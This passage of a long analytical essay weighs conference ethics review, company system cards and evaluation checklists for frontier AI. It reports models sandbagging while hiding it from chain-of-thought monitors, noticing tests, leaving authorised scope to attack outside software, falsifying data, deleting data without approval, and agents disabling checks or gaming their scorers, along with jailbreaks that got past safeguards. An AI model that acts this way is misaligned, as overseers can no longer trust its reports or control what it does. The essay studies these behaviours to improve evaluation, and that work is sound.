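Most requests were less demanding. Two thirds of the reviews recommended adding material to the paper, while 6% recommended removing some. About half asked authors to identify or discuss an issue, and about a quarter asked for steps to reduce a harm. NeurIPS checked that authors had made the changes before final acceptance only for papers it had accepted conditionally. The sample leaves out 215 rejected papers whose ethics reviews are not public, and those papers may have had more serious problems.

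The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes rejected submissions along with their reviews, so researchers can track what happens to them. ICLR encourages but does not require an ethics statement, and its reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) counted 107 flagged submissions in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026. They also confirmed by hand that 446 flagged papers had appeared elsewhere after being rejected or withdrawn.

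In 217 of these, almost half, they found no change related to the concern. In another 153, the authors had mainly changed how they described the work. Only 76, or 17%, had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying details from data, restricting access or adding a safety evaluation.

This is the best evidence so far that ethics review rarely redirects research, but the 83% who didn't change their methods or procedures weren't all evading a valid criticism. In most of the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern, and that reviewer may sometimes have been wrong. Rewriting can also be the right response. For example, removing the word "effective" from a claim about an untested sandbox would count in the study as a mainly rhetorical change. The researchers also acknowledge that they would miss authors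 who abandoned a project because of a flag, so the study could understate the effect of ethics review.

The original reviewers also no longer had any say over the papers in the sample, which Nishi and colleagues think explains much of the result. In the review histories, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. The next conference might never learn about the reviewers' concern. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview responded, so the evidence about motives is thin. One of the three called peer review "really about an editorial process".

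Their main proposal is that authors should confidentially tell the next conference they submit to about earlier flags and say whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. This would press authors to respond to concerns without forcing them to accept bad criticism.

### DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

A journal's reviewers reportedly got much more safety analysis from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In January 2025, the company released the weights of its reasoning model R1 with a preprint that described the training and gave benchmark scores but reported no dedicated safety evaluation. The preprint discussed safety mainly in describing a late training stage that rewarded harmless answers and made the model refuse some questions on a Chinese knowledge test.

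The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* that September. According to an editorial in the journal, reviewers had pointed out that the paper lacked information about safety tests, including how easily someone could build an unsafe model from R1. The researchers responded by adding details of how they had evaluated the model's safety and how it compared with rivals.

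The additions are substantive. The researchers describe a specific harm, that someone could get around the model's refusals and obtain plans for making explosives, and explain that stronger reasoning could make those plans more workable. They also warn that further training could weaken the model's protections. A supplement reports results on public and in-house safety tests, in several languages and under attempted jailbreaks. The researchers rate the model's safety as moderate on its own, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much better with a separate risk control system. People who download the weights don't get that system, so only the moderate rating applies to them.

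The reviewers usefully improved what the public knew about R1's risks, but they could not make DeepSeek run the tests before it released the model. The weights had been public for almost eight months when the safety report appeared in *Nature*.

### Did the requirement build a habit?

Supporters of impact statements can accept that many early ones were poor and still hope that writing them gets researchers used to thinking about harm. Ashurst and colleagues reasonably argue that one year with little guidance was too short a trial to show what a requirement could achieve.

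The fall after 2020 is discouraging, though. Most authors apparently stopped discussing social impacts once it was no longer required, which suggests that the requirement hadn't quickly built a habit. The third who still did so may be an improvement on the share before 2020, but none of these studies measured that share for NeurIPS papers. For comparison, Barnett and colleagues cite a review of generative audio research in which fewer than 10% of papers discussed any potential negative impact.

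There is better evidence that reviewers can get authors to make changes, at least while the authors are waiting for a decision. By then the experiments are usually over, so reviewers can get a clearer description, an extra test or a narrower claim more easily than a safer experiment. Barnett and colleagues suggest collecting ethics statements with the abstracts, a week before the full papers. This might prevent some last-minute boilerplate, but a week is too short to redesign a study. Nishi and colleagues suggest an ethics review before authors collect their data. That could change the research itself, but conferences would have to find many more qualified reviewers, and some authors would wait months for approval of harmless work. Early review would be more practical if it were limited to experiments that could plausibly lead to serious harm.

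Reviewers' effect on papers should soon be easier to measure. ICML is publishing the original submission, anonymised reviews and author replies alongside the final text of every paper accepted in 2026. Researchers can use these to do a similar study to Nishi and colleagues' work on rejected papers, and check whether a reviewer's question about safety led the authors to run a new test or only to add text.

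## Do companies' model reports support their safety claims?

DeepSeek's report in *Nature* was unusual because outside reviewers read it before publication. Most companies instead publish a system card, which is their own report on a released model's tests, risks and safeguards. A system card usually contains far more evidence than the safety section of a research paper. But every safety claim depends on a series of judgements, and a long report can document most of them thoroughly and still leave one unsupported.

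### From a test score to a release

Readers can follow most of that chain, which starts with test results, in the biology chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One test had 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and Astra got credit for a question only if it picked every true statement from a list and no false ones. It scored 55.8%, while 36 human experts had averaged 22.1%.

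OpenAI infers from such results that Astra could help a beginner make a known biological weapon. It assumes that a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the beginner's main obstacles, and that a model that troubleshoots experiments well could help with it. The inference is plausible, but a written test doesn't show that a beginner with Astra's help would succeed in a laboratory. OpenAI says studies with people doing real laboratory work might still change its conclusion.

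OpenAI then compares the capability with a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model is rated High in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and Critical if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI uses four tests for the High level, each with a pass mark based on experts' scores. Astra passed three, and OpenAI rated it High as a precaution. The company still had to judge how much risk remained with its safeguards in place, then decide whether to release the model.

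One of the three passes depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 questions about practical know-how, or 63.3%, which is below the pass mark of 80%. It declined to answer another 16 fully, and OpenAI counted those as correct in case the model could have answered them correctly, which raised the score to 90%. The adjustment is sensible because it errs toward assuming danger, and readers who disagree can use the lower figure.

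When explaining the rating, OpenAI doesn't say how many of the four tests a model has to pass. This hardly matters when the company chooses the more cautious rating, but it matters more at the Critical level, where Astra fell short on all four current tests and OpenAI concluded that High safeguards were enough. On one of these tests, which involves predicting how mutations affect a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 against a pass mark of 0.60. It would have passed if the mark had been 0.40. OpenAI chose the mark after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that setting it was difficult.

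### Stein-Perlman's complaint

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which covers reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint was that models often seemed to do well on the tests, yet the companies usually didn't explain why the results meant that a model wasn't too dangerous. For example, OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats, but didn't say how it had reached that view or what result would change it. He also argued that the companies were not getting the best performance out of their models in tests, and that outsiders had too little information to tell how much this mattered.

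By this standard, the Astra card is an improvement, at least in biology. OpenAI gives the pass marks, explains where they came from, and reports human scores beside the model's on the tests for the High level. It also warns that its results are a lower bound on what the model can do. It explains less about how it turns a threshold rating into a decision about release.

### Two claims from September 2026

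Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, less than three weeks after OpenAI's card for Astra came out. The table lists one claim from each card. The Anthropic column is based on the executive summary, and the OpenAI column on the safeguards chapter.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model falls short of CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons | The safeguards are sufficient to release a model at the Critical cyber level |
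| Evidence | Results close to those of Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses | Attacks on the safeguards by OpenAI's automated systems and by outside testers |
| Decision rule | Disqualifying weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce experts | The safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Who checked | Anthropic; it cites outside findings only for a different claim, about AI research | Outside testers attacked the safeguards; OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leaders judged them sufficient |
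| Left out of the summary | Test scores and the names of the weaknesses | Details in an internal report that could help attackers |

Anthropic's summary introduces a longer public document. OpenAI's chapter is itself a summary, of an internal Safeguards Report that the public can't read.

### The threshold that Opus 5.5 did not reach

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, and has released it with expanded biological safeguards. Its argument about CB-2 relies on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also sells that model in a more restricted form as Fable 5.1, as its *System Card* (2026) for the two explains. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests, and it had not improved on "several of the weaknesses" that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1.

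This is a real argument because Anthropic says what a CB-2 model would have to do (stand in for rare experts) and gives a reason why Opus 5.5 can't. But "several" is vague. It leaves open whether Opus 5.5 has overcome some of the other disqualifying weaknesses, and how many would have to disappear before Anthropic changed its rating.

It also matters whether users can work around a model's weaknesses. In July, Anthropic used a similar argument to explain why Opus 5 could have lighter biological safeguards than Fable 5. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 5*, the company said the model wasted effort checking its own work, and misjudged the scope of tasks and over-engineered them. A skilled user might correct both problems with better instructions, but would find it much harder to make up for a lack of necessary knowledge.

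Thresholds have also changed recently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, such as a better understanding of the danger, but a reader comparing two cards needs to know whether the model or the threshold changed. The company can show this most easily by applying the old and new thresholds to the same model once.

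### Why is the misalignment risk "low"?

Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, and refers readers to the August report for the reasons. That report, organised much like a safety case, supports its assessment with eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Another claim is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so the report at least addresses the possibility that the modelling missed a route to harm. A separate section discusses how the assessment could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

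A critic can therefore challenge a particular claim and see what depends on it. But the report came out before Opus 5.5. One of its claims concerns the specific training processes of the models it covers, and most of the argument is about Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2". To apply the rating to Opus 5.5, a reader also has to accept that the new model's training and behaviour are similar enough to those of the earlier models.

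Anthropic has relied on comparisons with its other models all year. In May, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. In July, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 argued that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk. These arguments are efficient, and strong when the new model is weaker in every way that matters for safety.

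The September argument is a little different because Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card, and is level with it or slightly ahead at AI research. The company can no longer say that a stronger model's assessment already covers the risk, only that the difference is small. Small differences add up over several releases. If each of five releases is 3% more capable than the last on some dangerous task, the fifth is about 16% more capable than the model that went through the full assessment. Anthropic's periodic risk reports limit this drift if each one starts from fresh tests.

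The word "low" is also easy to apply too broadly. It refers only to catastrophic harm from misalignment. In the same summary, Anthropic reports that in tests of agents, without the extra safeguards it uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement for customers, begins its opening safety summary with the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit of behaviour. Both results can be true, because the tests measure different things.

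### Why Astra is Critical

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists seven points about Astra's release, starting with the fact that it is the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

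The best evidence comes from two long trials in which experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. In one, Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In the other trial, Astra gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

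The benchmark results are less convincing on their own. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI warns that the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled another and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

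Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results do not fit easily with a definition that mentions many hardened systems. The testers may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened".

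Even so, OpenAI was right to act on the rating. If Astra falls just short of Critical, the company has spent money on unnecessary precautions and annoyed some customers, whereas wrongly calling it safe could have harmed people outside the company. A claim that a model is dangerous therefore needs less evidence than a claim that it is safe enough to release.

### Are the safeguards sufficient?

The claim that the safeguards are sufficient needs more evidence. OpenAI combines refusals trained into the model with programs that monitor for misuse, bans on suspicious accounts and special access for vetted users. Its automated attacks found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and the company added countermeasures. Four private testing organisations then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Their access was useful because they could see which safeguard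 had blocked an attempt.

This is far better than naming a safeguard without testing it, but OpenAI doesn't state what result would have been bad enough to stop the release. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested Astra's biological safeguards and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. A stated threshold would help here, because nobody can tell from that figure alone whether the remaining 17.1% is acceptable.

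OpenAI argues that one harmful answer matters less than it seems, because an attacker would probably need tailored help at many steps. Suppose an attacker needs five answers, and each request has an independent 17.1% chance of getting through. The chance of getting all five on the first try is

0.171^5 ≈ 0.00015

or about one in 7,000. Now suppose the attacker can reword each request and try ten times. The chance becomes

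(1 − 0.829^10)^5 ≈ 0.44

These numbers are only illustrative, since real attempts aren't independent and some of the answers that get through may be harmless. But they show that the argument depends on stopping repeated attempts. The most useful evidence would be how quickly OpenAI detects and blocks someone who keeps trying, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

### Fewer flags and a weaker monitor

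OpenAI also claims that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In one test, OpenAI had each model produce the next turn in 54,218 past internal coding tasks and used an automated monitor to flag misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, and Sol received 73. The 53% drop is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

The comparison could still overstate Astra's improvement over Sol, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI removed every task in which either model had expressed such a suspicion, and serious flags were still about 57% lower for Astra. This is a good check, but it can't detect a suspicion that a model never writes down.

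The same overview also describes Astra as harder to monitor, because it is better at controlling its written chain of thought and reveals less incriminating information there. Fewer flags could therefore mean less misbehaviour, less detectable misbehaviour, or both. For the most destructive actions, less misbehaviour is the more likely explanation, because OpenAI's monitor also checks the model's actions, and deleting files is hard to disguise.

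To test subtler misbehaviour, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of the questions Sol had deliberately got wrong, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably if Astra tried it.

OpenAI rates Astra below Critical in biology, and below High in AI self-improvement, partly because it scored too low on certain tests. A low score is good evidence of inability only if the model was trying, so Astra's ability to hide underperformance weakens the support for these ratings. OpenAI saw the hidden underperformance when it had asked for it, so there is no particular reason to think that Astra held back in the real tests. On three of the four biology tests, a version of the model without the usual refusals got similar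 scores, so refusals are an unlikely explanation for the low scores on those tests. But if future models become even harder to monitor, companies will need other ways to show that a low score reflects inability.

### What the outside testers would not conclude

The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In the overview, OpenAI says that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. That may be true, but the overview leaves out how often Astra still left that scope when the instructions were vague.

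The institute cautions that Astra often considered whether the setting was simulated, and that it can't yet say how much this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was also cautious about a favourable result. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days to test, and Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo therefore believes that the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this caveat, since it weakens a favourable result.

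### Critics, corrections and saturated tests

Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, objected in his review *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic could no longer use its usual tests to rule out that the model had reached the next threshold for autonomous AI research, and had relied on a survey of its employees instead. He still agreed with the decision to release the model, and thought other companies' procedures were worse. In July, he complained again that the tests of autonomy were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the results to distinguish them, and saw no sign of a fix.

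By September, Anthropic was using a more concrete rule, based on whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development work. It reports that its internal measures don't show such a doubling and that outside testing supports its conclusion. A doubling is easier to discuss than a general impression among staff, but outsiders can't easily measure how fast a company works, and even insiders may struggle to separate the effect of AI from that of more employees and computing power.

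Companies also revise their cards after publication. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI clarified how its alignment tests related to training, added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and removed a graph to reduce confusion. Later that month, it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. OpenAI doesn't say whether critics prompted any of these changes. Anthropic corrected its Opus 4.8 card, which had said that one test had a limit of one million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) when the budget was unlimited. Such details matter because a model may do better with a larger budget.

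These dated change logs let anyone who quoted the original card see what changed. A company that publicly admits a mistake also gives readers some reason to trust the figures it leaves unchanged.

### Who decides what "safe" means?

A broader criticism is that companies choose the risks, write the thresholds, run most of the tests and then judge the results. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, argue that this gives companies power over what safety means. They analysed 75 public documents, collected by July 2025, from searches of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic websites for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability". About half were updates on policies and safety measures. Most of the rest were opinion pieces, and only nine were help pages or research documents.

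De and colleagues used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language makes some arrangements of power seem normal. They found that the companies described safety as a responsibility shared with users and governments, but rarely made clear who would be accountable for actual harm. The companies also supported regulation in ways that suited them. Anthropic asked for rules as "surgical" as possible, and Google urged governments to be cautious about new liability for AI systems.

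The study is good evidence of how these companies talk, but it can't show whether a threshold is too lenient or a test is badly designed. Researchers using this method also look for power in language and will usually find some. A company that asks for narrow regulation may be protecting its profits or may sincerely think broad rules would fail, and the wording is the same in both cases.

Astra's rating is a partial counterexample to the criticism that OpenAI always defines safety to suit itself. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, applied it to its own product, and then had to pause internal work that didn't meet the stricter safeguards. However, customers can also see from the rating that the model is powerful. The criticism fits the release decision better, since OpenAI both set the standard for what was sufficient and decided that it had met it.

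### What companies keep back

Some of the secrecy is clearly justified. OpenAI doesn't name the browser or operating system that Astra broke into, because people could attack the software before its makers fix the flaws. Once the fixes are released, this reason no longer applies. OpenAI can then publish the names, and outsiders can check whether the flaws were as serious as it claimed.

Published test details stay dangerous for longer in biology. OpenAI tests its safeguards with three detailed scenarios of biological attacks, and a published scenario could still help an attacker years later. Instead of publishing them, the company showed them to selected outsiders for feedback, which is a reasonable compromise. Readers would benefit more if those outsiders also published a short statement on whether the scenarios covered the main dangers.

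Competition is another common reason for saying little. If a company explained exactly how it had trained a model to resist jailbreaks, its rivals would benefit from that expensive work. The explanation might also help the public, because every company's customers would be safer if the method spread. Competition is a weaker excuse for withholding test results, which reveal much less about how to build a model.

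These reasons apply only weakly to the decision rule. An attacker would gain little from learning that OpenAI requires a certain refusal rate, or that Anthropic would change its CB-2 rating if a model overcame three weaknesses described in general terms. Companies could publish such rules before testing the next model, so that nobody could adjust the standard to fit the result.

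## Which criteria have researchers proposed, and how do they sort real papers?

Readers can also set their standard before they see the result, by choosing a list of questions and asking the same ones of every paper. Researchers have published several such lists. Some are meant to show whether work that claims to improve safety does, and others whether a company has described its tests well enough for anyone to judge them.

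### The x-risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a questionnaire that safety researchers can attach to their own papers. An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Seven of the questionnaire's 15 questions take written answers, and the other eight have checkboxes.

The table shortens the questions and gives the answers from one of their completed examples, which covers *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a well-known paper by other researchers. That paper's method, adversarial training, makes an image classifier more reliable by training it on images with small changes chosen to fool it.

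| Question | Answer for adversarial training |
|---|---|
| 1. How should the work reduce existential risk? | A goal that resists attack is harder for a powerful AI system to exploit |
| 2. Which hazards does it reduce directly? | Mainly badly specified goals and systems that game them |
| 3. Which contributing factors does it improve indirectly? | Layered defences, the cost of safety features, monitoring, safety culture |
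| 4. What future disaster could it help prevent? | A system with power over human lives games its goal |
| 5. Are the findings fragile? | Not ticked |
| 6. Is it implausible that a practical system could ever far outperform people at this task? | Ticked |
| 7. Does the approach depend strongly on human reliability? | Not ticked |
| 8. Does it trade off strongly against capability or profit? | Ticked |
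| 9. How does it improve safety more than capability? | It lowers ordinary accuracy and makes training much more expensive |
| 10. How might it speed up capabilities or the risk itself? | This paper doesn't, but related work has improved language models |
| 11. Does it advance the usual tasks of capabilities research? | Not ticked |
| 12. Does it help with general goals such as reasoning or planning? | Not ticked |
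| 13. Do people with more general ability do better at the task? | Not ticked |
| 14. Does the safety come from advancing other capabilities? | Not ticked |
| 15. What else is uncertain? | Few real systems use the method because of its costs, which may fall |

The first answer connects altered photographs to the future of humanity. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a powerful system pursuing a measurable goal would look for flaws in how people had defined it, much as an attacker looks for flaws in a classifier. A goal trained to withstand attack should have fewer flaws. They concede that the small image changes in the paper may have little to do with such goals, but they expect the training method to carry over. The reasoning is long, but a reader can see every step, including the one Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt.

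The answer about capability is easier to check. If a method makes a classifier less accurate and more expensive, its author can't easily pass off general progress as safety. But the sheet doesn't give or require figures for either effect. In the body of the paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much the method improves a safety score and how it affects a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on a standard image test. An author can still fill in the whole sheet with arguments, without taking either measurement.

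The tick boxes are weaker. A tick in any of the eight marks a possible problem, so leaving a box empty is both the most flattering answer and the least work. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain their tick in the box about costs but not the one in the box about outperforming people.

Two other examples cover papers that Hendrycks co-wrote. One introduced text adventure games that test whether agents behave morally. In its sheet, the team disclosed that they had sped up a popular software library for running language models, and that this contributes to capabilities research. They left the box about general goals unticked because similar tools already existed. Readers may think they should have ticked it, but can only question the choice because the team disclosed the change. The sheet for the other paper, on detecting unusual inputs, mentions that the method could help entrench totalitarian regimes,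 then says that "the myriad benefits outweigh this risk" without comparing the two.

The list of general goals behind the twelfth question includes recursive self-improvement, so Zhang and colleagues would have to tick that box for both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. But nothing on the sheet concerns how researchers ran their experiment, so they could complete it without mentioning a sandbox. The sheet is a tool for checking capability work labeled as safety research, and it would be of little use for judging a capabilities paper that lists few precautions.

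### Do questionnaires increase safety-washing?

In the comments under Scholl's LessWrong post, someone recommended the sheets as a remedy for the habit he had named, and a critic replied that they would probably make it worse. The critic compared them to the safety questionnaires that psychology students fill in before running a study. Most students, the critic said, did what they had planned anyway and adjusted the form just before the deadline, while the very conscientious ones saw a chance to prove how well they could tick boxes.

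The critic's example was a sheet attached to a new paper on using AI to forecast world events. The sheet's argument was that better forecasts could help political leaders cope with the turbulence that AI might cause. The critic wrote that, at that level of abstraction, almost any AI paper reduces existential risk in some scenario. The critic had spent about two years building a forecasting platform, but stopped after concluding that the work didn't matter much for alignment. If such sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to claim a benefit.

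A defender, who disclosed working for Hendrycks, agreed that people would exploit questionnaires but thought they already exploited vagueness far more. Without a sheet, the forecasting researchers could still tell funders that their paper helped with safety, and could change the explanation to suit each listener. A sheet would commit them to one written explanation, and critics could challenge specific answers. Researchers with a capabilities paper would then have to either admit that it is one or construct "a contorted and falsifiable argument".

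The critic was able to attack the forecasting claim because it was in writing, which gives the defender some support. The exchange also supports the critic, because the claim was too general to refute. "Better forecasts could help leaders" will be true in some possible future whatever the paper contains. Writing a claim down makes it easier to challenge only if the authors also say what would count against it.

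Hendrycks and Mazeika accept such indirect benefits because, they argue, accidents in complex systems seldom have a single root cause, so requiring every paper to fix a specific failure would exclude work on things like monitoring and safety culture. This is a good argument about accidents, but it also lets almost any paper claim an indirect benefit. A sensible compromise would be to accept indirect benefits and ask for one observable sign of them, such as another team using the monitoring tool.

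The two commenters disagreed less about who should have to fill in a sheet. The defender was also a bit worried about requiring one at every conference, and the short, late impact statements at NeurIPS suggest the worry was justified. The defender proposed requiring sheets only for papers that claim to be about AI safety or whose authors seek AI safety funding. Those researchers already discuss safety, so the sheet wouldn't push them to start.

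Tying the sheet to funding also creates a problem, because authors gain most from overstating a benefit when money is at stake. The defender hoped that funders and reviewers would challenge the answers, and admitted that no sheet could help if they only checked that the boxes were filled in. Neither commenter had data on whether sheets change what researchers do.

### STREAM

A reporting standard avoids some of this dispute because it covers facts that authors should already have. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, with 28 criteria in six groups, for benchmark tests of whether an AI model has dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

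| Group | Criteria | Example of what a company should report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | Which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Who graded the answers, and how often graders agreed |
| Getting the best from the model | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | The number of runs and the uncertainty |
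| Comparison | 5 | How people scored on the test, and who they were |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

A single test rarely has to meet all the criteria, because some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automated graders. A report partly satisfies a criterion if it includes a stated minimum, and fully satisfies it if it also includes most of the further details. When a detail could help an attacker, a company can give it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead. This option would suit OpenAI's unpublished attack scenarios.

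*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scores three reports from spring 2025 using STREAM, which all three researchers had worked on. In OpenAI's report on o3, one test about laboratory protocols at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and another test met 8 of 22. No test in Anthropic's report on Claude 4 met more than 11 of 23. The highest score in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19.

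The companies often left out different things. Of the 23 criteria in the researchers' overall count, 16 were partly or fully met by at least one report, so each company could improve by copying the others. No report met any of the other seven, even partly. All three lacked, among other details, a sample question, a full account of how testers got the model to perform at its best, and an explanation of what results would have overturned the company's conclusion.

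Such details can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, so o3 seemed no better. The test's developers recommend a harder format that requires finding every correct answer, and in that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The recommendation came out after OpenAI's report, but OpenAI could still have helped readers by warning that the easier format might no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. OpenAI's card for Astra reports a virology test in the harder format.

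Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. In one comparison, the experts had taken a harder version of the test, which favors the model. Even so, performing about as well as an expert suggests a very different level of risk from outperforming the previous Gemini model.

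STREAM measures reporting and leaves readers to judge the quality of the test. A company that ran a bad test and described it completely would get full marks, although critics could then see that the test was bad. The three reports are also old now, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

This version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to AI self-improvement would be fairly straightforward, and a few of the criteria transfer almost unchanged. For example, Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents. STREAM's criteria for human graders would require them to say who examined the agents, how, and how often two examiners agreed.

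McCaslin and colleagues also describe two related proposals from 2025. "Audit Cards" record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the testers' computing resources and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. A checklist by Paskov, Byun and others covers how to run and report an evaluation, and recommends registering the analysis in advance.

### Six questions for a capabilities paper

The x-risk sheet is for papers that claim to make AI safer, and STREAM is for tests of dangerous capabilities. A paper on a self-improving agent may fit neither category. The six questions below draw on the parts of both that apply to such a paper, and on the idea from safety engineering that every safeguard should match a harm. They were written for this reference, and nobody has validated them as a standard.

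1. **Do the authors name a route to harm?** A "yes" needs a cause, a path and something that would suffer.
2. **Do they tie each safeguard to a route?** "We used a sandbox" isn't enough, but "the sandbox keeps a faulty script away from other users' files" is.
3. **Did anyone test the safeguards?** The authors should report what happened when someone tried to cause the harm anyway.
4. **Do they report failures and how they looked for them?** "We found none" counts only with an account of the search.
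5. **Do they state the limit of their conclusion?** It might hold only for one model, one server or one kind of task.
6. **Do they separate any safety gain from a gain in capability?** This applies only if they claim a safety gain.

The table applies the questions to three papers on self-improving agents. "No" means the safety sections don't contain the answer, though the work may have been done.

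| Question | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to harm | Partly: edits chosen for their scores could add vulnerabilities, but the paper doesn't say who would suffer | Yes: agents that learn from biased review decisions could amplify the bias | Yes: an agent could read its hidden grade or change how the system grades it |
| Safeguards tied to routes | Partly: the sandbox and time limit are, the narrow task and monitoring aren't | Partly: withheld tests have their own purpose, but most other measures share a general one | Yes: the main controls each address a stated failure |
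| Safeguards tested | No: no reported attempt to defeat one | No: no reported attempt to defeat one | Partly: agents attacked the scoring programs, but nobody attacked the sandbox |
| Failures and search | Partly: an appendix describes an agent that disabled a check, but the extent of the search is unclear | No: gaming appears as a risk, without a search for it | Yes: four incidents, the outcome of 104 runs, and a gap in the search |
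| Limit of the conclusion | Partly: larger versions could be unsafe, but this one "was never unsafe" | Yes: withheld tests don't stop all gaming, and the safeguards may not keep up with stronger systems | Yes: no escapes seen, but no measured rate |
| Safety gain separated | Partly: hallucination has its own score, without coding scores beside it | Does not apply: no measured safety gain | Does not apply: no measured safety gain |

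*Infinity Machine* comes out ahead, mainly because its author, Ganesan, is specific about what went wrong. In the three runs without human approval, each scoring program had to withstand 18 to 24 attempts to fool it. Ganesan also says he thinks the main remaining risk lies in the scoring programs he wrote himself. Agents could exploit two of them for a full round before he fixed them.

*Hyperagents* is better than the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine paper at stating limits. Zhang and colleagues write that their safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible" as such systems grow more capable. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper is better at reporting failures, because it describes the agent that disabled a check. Neither paper is clearly ahead overall. Adding up the rows would rank them, but only by assuming that a frank statement about limits is worth as much as a report of a real failure.

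### Cells that could go the other way

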